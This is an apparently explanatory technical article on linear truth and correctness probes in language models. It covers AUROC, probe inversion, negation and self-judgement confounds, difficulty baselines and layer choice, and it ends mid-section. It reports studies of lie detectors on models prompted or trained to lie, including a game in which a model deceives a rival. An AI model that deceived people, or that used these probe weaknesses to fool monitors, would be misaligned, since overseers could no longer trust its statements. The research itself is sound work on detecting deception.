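# Why linear truthfulness and correctness probes work on some models and fail on others

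## What a truth probe is and how its success is measured

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing a sentence and computes from them a score for whether the sentence is true. Most truth probes are linear, which means the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Researchers build them because a model's output is an unreliable guide to what the model has computed. Models write falsehoods fluently, sometimes because those falsehoods were common in their training text and sometimes because a prompt encouraged them. A working probe would let an auditor check a statement without relying on the model's output.

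A probe trained on one model may separate true sentences from false ones almost without error, while a probe trained the same way on a second model, with the same sentences, does no better than chance or scores false sentences above true ones. The second model's activations may contain no usable information about truth at the point where the probe reads them. Or the information may be there, but the probe has learned some other property that correlated with truth in the training sentences. These two problems need different fixes, and a single accuracy figure isn't enough to tell which one occurred.

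*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but the activation probes did much worse on models trained to lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had models play characters such as a conspiracy theorist, and many of the eight earlier probes it tested failed on the falsehoods those characters told.

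### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each vector on its own. Each component adds its result to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The numbers in it at a given layer and token are activations, and most probes take these activations as input.

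OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7b, two models from Meta with about 7 billion parameters each, have 32 layers. Each layer produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token, so an eight-token sentence yields 256 vectors. A probe usually reads only one of these, and most studies choose one at the final token or the full stop because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The earth is round", the vector for "The" holds nothing about "round", and a judgement on the whole sentence can appear only at the last word or after it.

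### Two ways to fit the weights

Write x for the activation vector and w for a list of weights of the same length. A logistic probe computes

p(x) = σ(w·x + k), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·x multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adds the results, k is a constant, and σ maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts w and k until p is close to 1 for the sentences labelled true and close to 0 for those labelled false.

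A mass-mean probe needs no such search. Its weights are

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

the average activation of the true sentences minus the average activation of the false ones. Ranking sentences takes only w·x. To get a yes or a no, one also needs a cut-off, and *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical question answering that compares both kinds of probe at the same layer, puts it halfway between the projected averages of the two classes.

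Researchers call the resulting w a truth direction, but it may not represent truth, since either method returns a direction that separates the labels in one dataset, whatever the reason. The two methods can also return different directions from the same data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested such directions by adding them to the activations of false statements and recording whether LLaMA-2-13B then labelled the statements true. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident in the false statements as it is in true ones. For probes trained on sentences about cities, the mass-mean direction scored 0.77 and the logistic direction 0.13, although the two classified statements about equally well.

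### AUROC

A probe's success is usually measured by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true sentence higher than a randomly chosen false one. For example, a probe might give three true sentences scores of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three false ones scores of 0.9, −0.2 and −1.0. It scores the true sentence higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, all except 0.3 against 0.9, so its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

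AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change with the cut-off. If we add 2 to all six scores and keep the cut-off at 0, the probe labels every sentence true and its accuracy falls from 83% to 50%, but the AUROC stays at 0.89. Such shifts also happen with real probes. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) applied a classifier trained on prepared statements to 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b. At the best layer, the AUROC was 0.76, but accuracy at the default cut-off was only 64% because the classifier labelled about 70% of the sentences true. Choosing a cut-off using some of the new sentences raised accuracy on the rest to 71%.

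An AUROC of 0.5 means that the scores contain no usable ordering. An AUROC of 0 means that every false sentence outranks every true one, so the scores contain as much information as they would with a perfect AUROC of 1. Reversing the sign of w turns the 0 into a 1, just as it would turn 0.11 into 0.89. But knowing that the sign needs reversing requires labelled examples from the new condition, which a person who relies on the probe for labels does not have. Small test sets can also produce extreme AUROCs by chance. With three true and three false sentences, random scores give an AUROC of exactly 0 one time in twenty.

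### Three kinds of failure

Poor in-domain performance means the probe does badly on held-out examples from its own training dataset. The information may be missing from the probed layer or present in a form that no weighted sum can extract, the labels may be wrong, or there may be too few examples. In-domain accuracy also varies considerably between models. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) fitted logistic probes to the activations of six models on ten question-answering and classification datasets. Average accuracy was 78.1% for GPT-J and 89.8% for UnifiedQA, a model built for question answering.

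A probe can pass that test and still transfer poorly, with scores falling towards chance on a different dataset, prompt or model. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes trained on single statements or short conversations did very badly on longer conversations in which the lie came before the end. Adding a fixed closing phrase about thinking about truth and lies improved the results considerably, so at least part of the missing signal was recoverable.

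A probe can be tested in a new condition either frozen, with its old weights, or refitted, with new weights learned from the new data. Only refitting makes sense between unrelated models, because coordinate 17 in one model does not correspond to coordinate 17 in another. If a frozen probe fails where a refitted one succeeds, the activations still contain information that separates the labels, but along a different direction.

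A probe is inverted when its AUROC is well below 0.5. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports a clear case in Llama-3.1-8B. The model played a game in which it was supposed to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and give a rival the opposite. Two probes fitted on ally rounds both had perfect held-out accuracy on those rounds. On the same set of rival rounds, one had an AUROC of 0.986 for the true bit and the other 0.080. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always identical in ally rounds, so scores from those rounds could not show which of the two a probe was detecting. Someone who saw only the 0.080 result might well have concluded that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

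### The early probes and the negation objection

In an early study, Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six subjects, trained a classifier on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy reached 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7b, using each model's best layer. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave at most 57% accuracy on any subject. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe, but later work on linear probes addressed the same question and used the same data.

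Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), completes each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", subtracts the average activation of each group to remove the trace of the word itself, and looks for a linear probe whose two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1 without both sitting at 0.5. For each question it minimises

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

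CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. The formula doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", and Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading scored higher on each test set. Accuracy measured this way cannot fall below 50%, so it would not show whether a probe had inverted true and false.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argued that such probes fail when the word "not" is added to a sentence. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on LLaMA 30b, an older Meta model, and trained it on sentences without negation. Accuracy was 81% to 83% on scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% on negated versions of such facts. Across these and a second dataset of negated sentences about companies, five of six tests came out below chance. Adding the original facts and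 the negated company sentences to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%. CCS did no better on the same model, with accuracies from 50% to 57%. At the last layer, its average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one, so it had learned to detect negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) later showed that this weakness is more general, because unsupervised methods can settle on whatever feature is most prominent.

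A probe learns to predict labels, and people can label only sentences whose truth is clear to them. In any such dataset, truth will nearly coincide with other properties, such as being commonly believed, being easy to verify online, or being both true and free of negation. Better datasets can separate truth from some of these properties, but separating it from all of them would require sentences that nobody can label with confidence.

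Some of the problems come from the datasets and appear even without a language model. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on only the wording of statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", then tested them on the same statements with "not" inserted. A tree-based classifier that had memorised city-country pairs scored 35%, because inserting "not" reversed the label of every memorised pair.

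The objection correctly limits what a good score can prove, but it does not explain why the same sentences, with the same coincidences in them, can give a sound probe on one model and an inverted one on another. Marks and Tegmark responded to the objection by using simpler statements and matched negations, and found that probes generalised better on larger LLaMA-2 models. They suggested that, besides truth, a model may represent a feature such as "close association", which links Paris with France whether or not the sentence contains "not". The probe's behaviour then depends on which of the two features is stronger in that model.

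### The two-feature calculation

A short calculation makes the suggestion exact. Let y be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. Let c be +1 if the city and country named in it belong together and −1 if they do not. For plain statements c equals y: "Paris is in France" has +1 for both and "Paris is in Japan" has −1 for both. For negated statements c equals −y, since "Paris is not in France" is false and still names a matching pair. Now suppose that the activation is

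x = a·y·u + b·c·v + noise,

where u and v are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the positive numbers a and b give the strength of each feature in the model.

Train a mass-mean probe on plain statements. The true ones average a·u + b·v and the false ones the negative of that, so the weights are

w = 2(a·u + b·v).

Test this probe on negated statements. The true ones now average a·u − b·v, the false ones again the negative, and the gap between the average scores of the two classes is

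2(a·u + b·v) · 2(a·u − b·v) = 4(a² − b²).

The probe works if a exceeds b, performs at chance if they are equal, and gives inverted predictions if b is larger. On the training distribution, the gap is 4(a² + b²), which is positive in all three cases. The table gives numerical examples, with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every direction.

| Truth a | Association b | Gap, plain statements | AUROC, plain | Gap, negated statements | AUROC, negated |
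|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 0.999 | 12 | 0.97 |
| 1.58 | 1.58 | 20 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 0.999 | −12 | 0.03 |

Each row represents a different model, and all three are given the same sentences and the same fitting procedure. Their in-domain scores are identical, and more testing on plain statements would not distinguish them. All three models have a separate direction for truth, including the one where the probe inverts.

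A mixed test set can hide the inversion. If the probe from the last row is tested without noise on equal numbers of plain and negated statements, true sentences score 10 or −6 and false ones score 6 or −10. The true sentence scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. The probe ranks one half of the data perfectly and the other half exactly backwards, but the combined score makes it look mediocre.

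When the probe is trained on the mixture, c equals y in half the statements and is its opposite in the other half. The b terms therefore cancel in the class averages, the weights become 2a·u, and the gap is 4a² for both plain and negated statements. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements to the training data improved transfer, mostly to other negated statements. But balancing the data removes only the effect of the property that was balanced, and Levinstein and Herrmann list many candidate properties.

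Real activations hold far more than two features, but the two-feature model has some empirical basis. *Truth is universal*, a summary of work on Gemma, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 models, describes one direction that follows truth in general and a second that depends on whether the sentence is negated.

The rule holds only roughly for logistic probes. Marks and Tegmark prove that when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the direction Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), which gives less weight to noisy directions. If the noise is equal in all directions, this is the mass-mean direction, and the table holds for both probes. If the noise variance along v in the last row is raised from 1 to 16, the comparison for the logistic probe becomes a²/1 against b²/16, or 1 against 0.25. Its AUROC on negated statements is then 0.83, while the mass-mean probe, fitted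 to the same data, still inverts at 0.30. The rule is even less exact with finite samples. When a plane separates the training examples perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty on large weights drifts towards the boundary with the widest margin, whose position depends only on the few examples nearest to it.

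## Deciding what the probe should predict

The city sentences have the same labels for every model, because "Paris is in Japan" is false whichever model processes it. Using them with a new model changes only the activations. Many probes instead predict answer correctness, meaning whether the model's own answer to a question is right, and those labels change with the model. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) gave two models the same school mathematics problems with four options each. Qwen2.5-7B chose the right option for 47.8% of them and Llama-3.1-8B for 32.6%. The two sets of correctness labels must therefore differ on at least 15% of the problems, and they would differ on 49% if the models' errors were independent.

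Moving a correctness probe to a new model therefore changes both the target and the representation, and refitting the probe accounts only for the change in representation. If refitted probes reach an AUROC of 0.85 on one model and 0.70 on another, the first model may represent correctness more clearly, or its errors may just be easier to predict.

A third possible target is uncertainty, measured by how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. Measuring it doesn't require an answer key, but low uncertainty doesn't mean the answers are correct. If a model answers "Sydney" all ten times it is asked for the capital of Australia, its uncertainty is zero by this measure even though every answer is wrong.

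### How each label is made

The simplest labels come from an answer key. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to model outputs, pairs each question with a correct answer and an incorrect one, and its probe reads the last token of each version. Because every question appears once in each class, the probe cannot use a question's difficulty to predict the label. But the researcher supplies the answers, including some that the model would never have given, so the target is closer to whether a statement is true than to whether the model's own answer is correct.

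To label a model's own answers, researchers usually collect one greedy answer per question, with the model picking the most probable token at every step, and then grade it. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) graded short answers by word overlap with a reference answer and used GPT-4 for longer ones. Researchers grade code with unit tests.

A probe can learn errors in how answers were graded. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found that with a limit of 224 new tokens, 60.6% of one model's answers to school mathematics problems were graded correct. With a limit of 448, 94.2% of its readable answers were correct. Many of the answers originally graded wrong were solutions cut off by the token limit, so a probe trained on those grades could have scored well by predicting which solutions would be long.

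A single greedy answer also doesn't show how reliably a model solves a question, so researchers can sample several answers and train the probe to predict the share that are correct. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports probes that do this on Qwen3 models, with a Brier score (the forecasts' mean squared error, where lower is better) of 0.157 for the 1.7B model and 0.121 for the 14B model. The larger model's signal may be clearer, but Brier scores also depend on how often a model succeeds. For single yes-or-no outcomes, always forecasting the model's overall success rate p gives a score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%.

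The usual uncertainty label is semantic entropy. Kossen and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, used another language model to group those with the same meaning, and computed

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If seven answers mean Paris, two Rome and one Naples, H is 0.80. Ten equivalent answers give 0 and ten different ones give 2.30. A threshold then splits the questions into high and low entropy, at the point where the values in each half lie closest to that half's average. Since the threshold depends on the data, the same value of H can count as high for one model and low for another. For programs, wording is a poor guide to meaning, so *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) groups solutions by how they behave under symbolic execution, a method that analyses what a program does without running it on particular inputs.

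A model's accuracy also determines the balance between the classes. If a model answers 94% of questions correctly, a classifier that labels every answer correct is 94% accurate, while on a model that solves 40% of its tasks the best constant guess is 60% accurate. AUROC removes this difference, but the estimate is still imprecise when there are few errors. In one of Kirin's tests, only about 19 held-out answers were wrong, and the 95% interval for the AUROC gain from hidden states ran from 0.004 to 0.290. Discarding correct answers until the classes are equal doesn't make the estimate more precise. It also doesn't change the fact that a strong model's errors come mostly from hard questions, while a weak model gets questions of all difficulties wrong.

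### The answer key, the model's answer and its self-judgement

Early studies found that probes were often more accurate than the models' own outputs, and some researchers took the gap as a sign that models "lie". In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined individual disagreements between probe and output in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims, a linear probe on GPT-J was 71.0% accurate and the model's outputs were 50.4% accurate. On yes-no questions from web searches, the figures were 62.5% and 61.8%. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong, the only ones that resemble deception, were rare outside CREAK. More often, one of the two was unsure, or each did better on different questions. On science questions, a weighted average of probe and output was 90.5% accurate, compared with 88.6%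 for the probe and 84.1% for the output.

Another reason for the gap was that only the probes had been trained on labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on question-answer pairs, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 points on the science questions and by 4.0 on CREAK.

Park and colleagues separated the two targets by fitting two probes to the same activations, one to predict the right option and one to predict the option the model would choose. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probe for the right option was 21.3 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B's own answers and 19.6 points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B's. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the gap was 0.0 points for Qwen and 0.2 for Llama. On questions about age stereotypes, it was 9.3 points for Qwen and 29.3 for Llama, so the gap can depend heavily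 on the model. When a model is nearly always right, as on ARC-Challenge, the two labels are nearly the same, so we can't tell from a good score which one a probe has learned.

A correctness probe may also pick up self-judgement, which is whether the model, asked afterwards, says its answer was right. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this on answers for which correctness and self-judgement disagree. The design has four cells:

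| | Model endorses its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

A probe that follows correctness should score B above C, and one that follows self-judgement should score C above B. With μ for the average activation in a cell, Lu compared three directions:

mixed = μA − μD

self-judgement = [(μA − μB) + (μC − μD)] / 2

correctness = [(μA − μC) + (μB − μD)] / 2

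The two-feature calculation applies directly if y is correctness and c is self-judgement, with strengths a and b respectively. Correctness and self-judgement agree in cells A and D and disagree in B and C, so the mixed direction's predictions of correctness are inverted in B and C whenever b is larger than a.

An ordinary correctness probe trains on all four cells, which weakens the confounder. Let r be the share of correct answers the model endorses minus the share of wrong answers it endorses. The weights are then 2(a·u + r·b·v), and the gap on conflicts is 4(a² − r·b²). In Lu's mathematics data, Llama-3.1-8B endorsed 40.5% of its correct answers and 23.3% of its wrong ones, so r is 0.17. If the features are perpendicular and keep the same strengths from training to test data, the probe inverts only when b is more than 2.4 times a.

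The probe still inverted. Lu used mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a film role, and read activations at the last token of the answer, before asking the model "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" The table gives AUROCs on conflict cases only, averaged over the middle and later layers. The "plain probe" is a mass-mean probe for correctness, fitted without self-judgement labels.

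| Model | Trained on, tested on | Plain probe, for correctness | Correctness direction, for correctness | Self-judgement direction, for self-judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths, films | 0.278 | 0.300 | 0.750 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films, maths | 0.347 | 0.368 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths, films | 0.206 | 0.222 | 0.823 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films, maths | 0.433 | 0.434 | 0.572 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths, films | 0.279 | 0.286 | 0.708 |
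| Qwen2.5-14B | Films, maths | 0.212 | 0.215 | 0.781 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths, films | 0.126 | 0.167 | 0.928 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films, maths | 0.314 | 0.441 | 0.776 |

In all eight transfers, the plain probe ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. The part of the probe that carried over to the new subject tracked self-judgement. When tested on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) and TruthfulQA, the same directions scored above 0.5 for self-judgement and below 0.5 for correctness in all 16 combinations. The difference between the two directions also remained in all eight transfers between mathematics and films after Lu removed the effects of answer length and of the probability the model assigned to its answer.

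The middle column is surprising because the averaging should have removed self-judgement from the correctness direction. If the two features were perpendicular, that direction's gap on conflicts within one subject would be 4a², which is never negative. If they overlap, with cosine ρ between u and v, the gap becomes 4(a² − ρ·a·b), which is −2 when a = 1, b = 3 and ρ = 0.5. Such overlap would explain why the correctness direction had an AUROC below 0.5 in seven of eight combinations of model and subject, even on held-out questions from its own subject. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.693 but fell to 0.222 when the same direction was applied to films.

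Despite these AUROCs, the directions do contain some information about correctness. When Lu used all four cells and controlled statistically for self-judgement, the transferred correctness direction still gave correct answers somewhat higher scores in all eight transfers, although it responded more strongly to self-judgement.

*The Value Axis* (2026) offers separate evidence that models represent something like self-judgement. It describes a direction in Qwen3-8B whose value separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUROC above 0.75 when read before the model replied to a question about its own answer. Changing the question from "correct?" to "incorrect?" reversed which reply scored higher, so the direction wasn't merely detecting the word "yes".

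Lu's conflict cases are highly selected. Each model answered every question eight times, and Lu kept only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. Lu then drew one of each per question and kept the pair only if the model judged both answers with at least 70% confidence. For OLMo-3-7B, this reduced 5,549 mathematics problems to 362. The results therefore do not show how common such conflicts are in ordinary use, and a probe that inverts on them may still rank most answers well. The results also come from directions built from averages, and a logistic probe might behave differently.

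Even within the selected data, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 75% of its wrong mathematics answers, while Qwen2.5-14B endorsed only 11%. Self-judgement therefore confounds probe results differently in each model, including models from the same family.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

Difficulty is another confounder, and it can produce a high AUROC by itself. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and a model solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. A probe that gives every easy question one score and every hard question a lower one has an AUROC of 0.90, although it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. If another model solves 70% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, the same scores give an AUROC of 0.60. Someone comparing the two models might conclude that the second represents correctness poorly, even though the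 probe detects difficulty equally well in both.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula. If λ is the fraction of all right-wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question, then

AUROC (pooled) = λ · AUROC (within questions) + (1 − λ) · AUROC (between questions).

Most studies collect one answer per question, so λ is 0 and the pooled figure includes no comparisons between answers to the same question. To test how high an AUROC difficulty alone can produce, Bulut took 192,315 public solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and predicted the success of each from the success of other attempts at the same problem. This predictor used neither the text of the problem nor the solution, and its AUROC was 0.873. Bulut then rebuilt a published type of probe that uses the hidden states of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at the fourth token of a solution. The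 probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its AUROC within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts was 0.496.

In Bulut's experiments, a baseline that used only facts about the problem, such as its topic and length, had a test AUROC of 1.0 for Gemma-4 E4B and about 0.7 for Ministral-3 3B. This suggests that the baseline's performance varies between models, but the evidence is weak because the Gemma figure comes from at most 16 runs.

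Prompt length is the easiest difficulty measure to check. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) probed Qwen3-4B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt, before it wrote any code. The model passed 40.1% of 444 programming tasks. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, against 0.657 for a classifier given only the prompt's length. The probe still scored 0.842 after a regression removed the linear effect of length from every coordinate, so length explains little of the result. Difficulty in general may explain nearly all of it, since each task was attempted only once and the probe used only activations from the prompt. Di Cicco did not compare the probe with the benchmark's easy, medium and hard ratings, which would have been a stronger baseline.

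Kirin's looped-model study makes the comparison among solutions to the same question. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. The study used Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times. The probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, using only solutions that had not yet stated an answer. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. On 1,164 further puzzles, Kirin used a baseline that combined the token probabilities with simple facts about each puzzle, such as the number of proof steps. This baseline reached 0.681, the hidden states reached 0.683, and the two together reached 0.734. The 95% interval for the combination's gain over the baseline just included zero.

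Puzzle difficulty did not fully explain the probe's performance. Given one right and one wrong solution to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, with an interval from 64% to 83%. But a word-frequency classifier that read the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so the probe may have used only information visible in the text. Most of the probe's success came from pairs in which the wrong solution went on to commit to an answer sooner than the right one.

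The result also did not clearly carry over to Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning produced Ouro-RLTT, or to school mathematics. The probe was right in 57% of 102 pairs on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking and in 53% of 253 pairs on school mathematics with Ouro-RLTT, and both intervals included chance. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking had often written very little reasoning by the point where the probe read it, and its usable pairs came from different puzzles, so Kirin could not tell whether the two models really differed.

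Other work with such baselines also finds small gains. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), adding hidden states to features of the prompt improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points. On questions about obscure facts, hidden states predicted correctness less well than the prompt features did. The model's output probabilities are another useful baseline. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compares them with probes on coding problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. On Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe had an AUROC of 0.677 and the output probabilities had 0.703. On DiffuCoder-7B, which writes code by gradually filling in masked text, the probe scored 0.842 and the best output measure 0.838, though from only 19 problems.

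### Uncertainty as the target

Kossen and colleagues argued that uncertainty should be easier to probe than correctness, because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it. They trained linear probes to predict high or low semantic entropy and used the probes' scores to detect wrong answers. These probes did about as well as ordinary correctness probes on the datasets used for training, but beat them by 2.2 to 10.5 AUROC points on datasets left out of training, depending on the model and answer length. The lead was largest on Mistral-7B.

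A test with changed prompts supports their interpretation. Adding a passage that contained the answer raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on trivia questions from 26% to 78% and lowered its average entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores also fell, even though it had never been trained on prompts with passages. One high score on biomedical questions was due to the question format, since many of the questions called for a yes or a no, which leaves little room for different answers.

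Probes trained to predict semantic entropy tend to miss errors that a model makes consistently, because consistent answers have low entropy even when they are wrong. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy itself and 0.77 to 0.92 for correctness probes. Models had learned the misconceptions and repeated them confidently. The better label therefore depends on whether a model's errors are mostly guesses or mostly mistakes it makes consistently, which can differ between models on the same questions.

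*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a probe with the entropy of the model's first output token, and which did better depended partly on what was being predicted. When the target was whether a model had failed to produce any correct answer in six attempts, the probe's AUROC was higher by 0.15 on a LLaMA model and 0.11 on a Gemma model, but the two were nearly equal on a Qwen model, at 0.877 and 0.879. Entropy was better at distinguishing hesitant errors from confident ones on all three models.

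Researchers have not settled whether models encode correctness and uncertainty separately. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama-3.1-8B they found 700 features that were more active when the model was uncertain, 255 that were more active when it was confidently wrong, and 102 that met both criteria. Switching off a single uncertainty feature could cut accuracy by 10 points, while switching off the features linked only to confident errors had almost no effect. They found similar results in Gemma-2-9B and concluded that the two signals are distinct.

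In Patel and colleagues' prediction tests on Llama, the error-only features predicted correctness at close to chance. Three of the features that met both tests reached an AUROC of 0.787, while the entropy of the model's output reached 0.805 without a probe. The error-only group was also sensitive to how answers were divided by entropy. Only 7.5% of its features kept their classification when Patel and colleagues split answers at the median instead of comparing the top and bottom quarters. The correctness signal that a linear probe could use in this model seems to be largely shared with uncertainty.

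*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) splits the last hidden state into a part that strongly affects the output and a part that barely affects it. The second part predicted correctness by itself, but adding it to the first barely improved the prediction.

The overlap is not universal. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several steps, on noisy inputs. Output confidence and token entropy separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, while a probe on the hidden states did better. A detector of noisy inputs recognised them with an AUROC of 0.986 but ranked answers by correctness with an AUROC of only 0.548.

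### Choosing and checking a label on a new model

1. Choose the label from the decision that the score will inform. To check claims in a text, use statement truth. To decide whether to trust the model's answer, grade its own answers. To decide when to sample again or abstain, semantic entropy may be enough, provided that confident errors are rare or something else catches them.

2. Make correctness and uncertainty labels afresh for each model, with the prompt and token limit it will have in use. Read a sample of the answers marked wrong, and count refusals and unfinished answers separately.

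3. Count the examples in the rarer class before fitting anything. Kirin required at least 30 wrong answers in the test data. Keep all answers to a question on the same side of the split between training and test data.

4. Sample several answers per question and report the AUROC within questions next to the pooled one. If only one answer per question is available, compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the question's length, subject and difficulty rating.

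5. Add the model's output probabilities to that baseline and report what the probe contributes beyond it, with an interval. When comparing two models, compare these contributions as well as the raw AUROCs.

6. Ask the model whether each answer was correct, and test the probe separately on answers where its reply disagrees with the grade. An AUROC well below 0.5 there means that the probe follows self-judgement, or something close to it, such as compliance with an instruction or a persona. Balancing the four cells in the training data is worth trying, but Lu's correctness direction was balanced in this way and still inverted, so the balanced probe needs the same test.

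## Choosing the layer, the token and the prompt

After labelling the data, a researcher must choose which activation vector the probe will read and which prompt the model will get. Even with the same model, sentences and labels, reading a different layer, such as layer 8 instead of layer 16, can make the difference between a working probe and an inverted one. The choice is harder when comparing models because the same layer number can correspond to different relative depths. Layer 12 is 46% of the way through Gemma-2-2b, which has 26 layers, but only 29% of the way through Gemma-2-9b, which has 42.

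### Four ways to pick a layer

The simplest way to choose a layer is to fit a probe at every layer and keep the one with the highest AUROC on validation examples. This works badly when many layers tie. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) used small neural networks as probes on Llama-3.1-8B. The best layers were 14, 15 and 17 on three natural-language datasets but 28 on a synthetic one, where several late layers reached an AUROC of 1.000, so the choice between them was arbitrary.

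When several layers tied for best, Von Klinski and colleagues chose the earliest. For most of the probes they tested on Llama 3.3 70B, this gave a layer near the middle of the network, but for two it gave layers 4 and 5. One of the two was trained on the same facts placed after an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and an early layer may well separate these examples by their wording. They moved the two probes to layers 22 and 36, which did best on a separate set of role-play lies. Validation examples from the training dataset share its confounders, so a probe that relies on those confounders can still get a perfect validation score.

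Picking the best of many layers also inflates the score if the researcher reports it on the same examples used to choose the layer. Di Cicco avoided this with nested cross-validation, which picks the layer inside each training split and scores it on the remaining data. Over 50 splits on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the procedure chose layer 30 sixteen times, layer 29 thirteen times and layer 33 eight times. Having more layers to choose from adds little to the inflation. If each layer's AUROC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the score for the best of 26 equally good layers will be about 0.040 too high on average, and for the best of 42 about 0.044. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probes for the characters in words, took 12 evenly spaced layers from every model and measured an inflation of 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy, with no consistent relation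 to model depth.

Averaging the probe scores of all layers removes the need to choose one. In all 18 conditions in *HalluTracer* (2026), this average had an AUROC 0.55 to 5.15 points higher than that of a single layer selected on training data. Averaging won't help if the probes at most layers have learned the same confounder.

Some researchers choose the layer before fitting any probe, by comparing the distance between the two classes with the spread inside each. With μ for the average of all activations, and V⁺ and V⁻ for the variances within the true and false classes, the ratio is

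R = (‖μ⁺ − μ‖² + ‖μ⁻ − μ‖²) / (V⁺ + V⁻).

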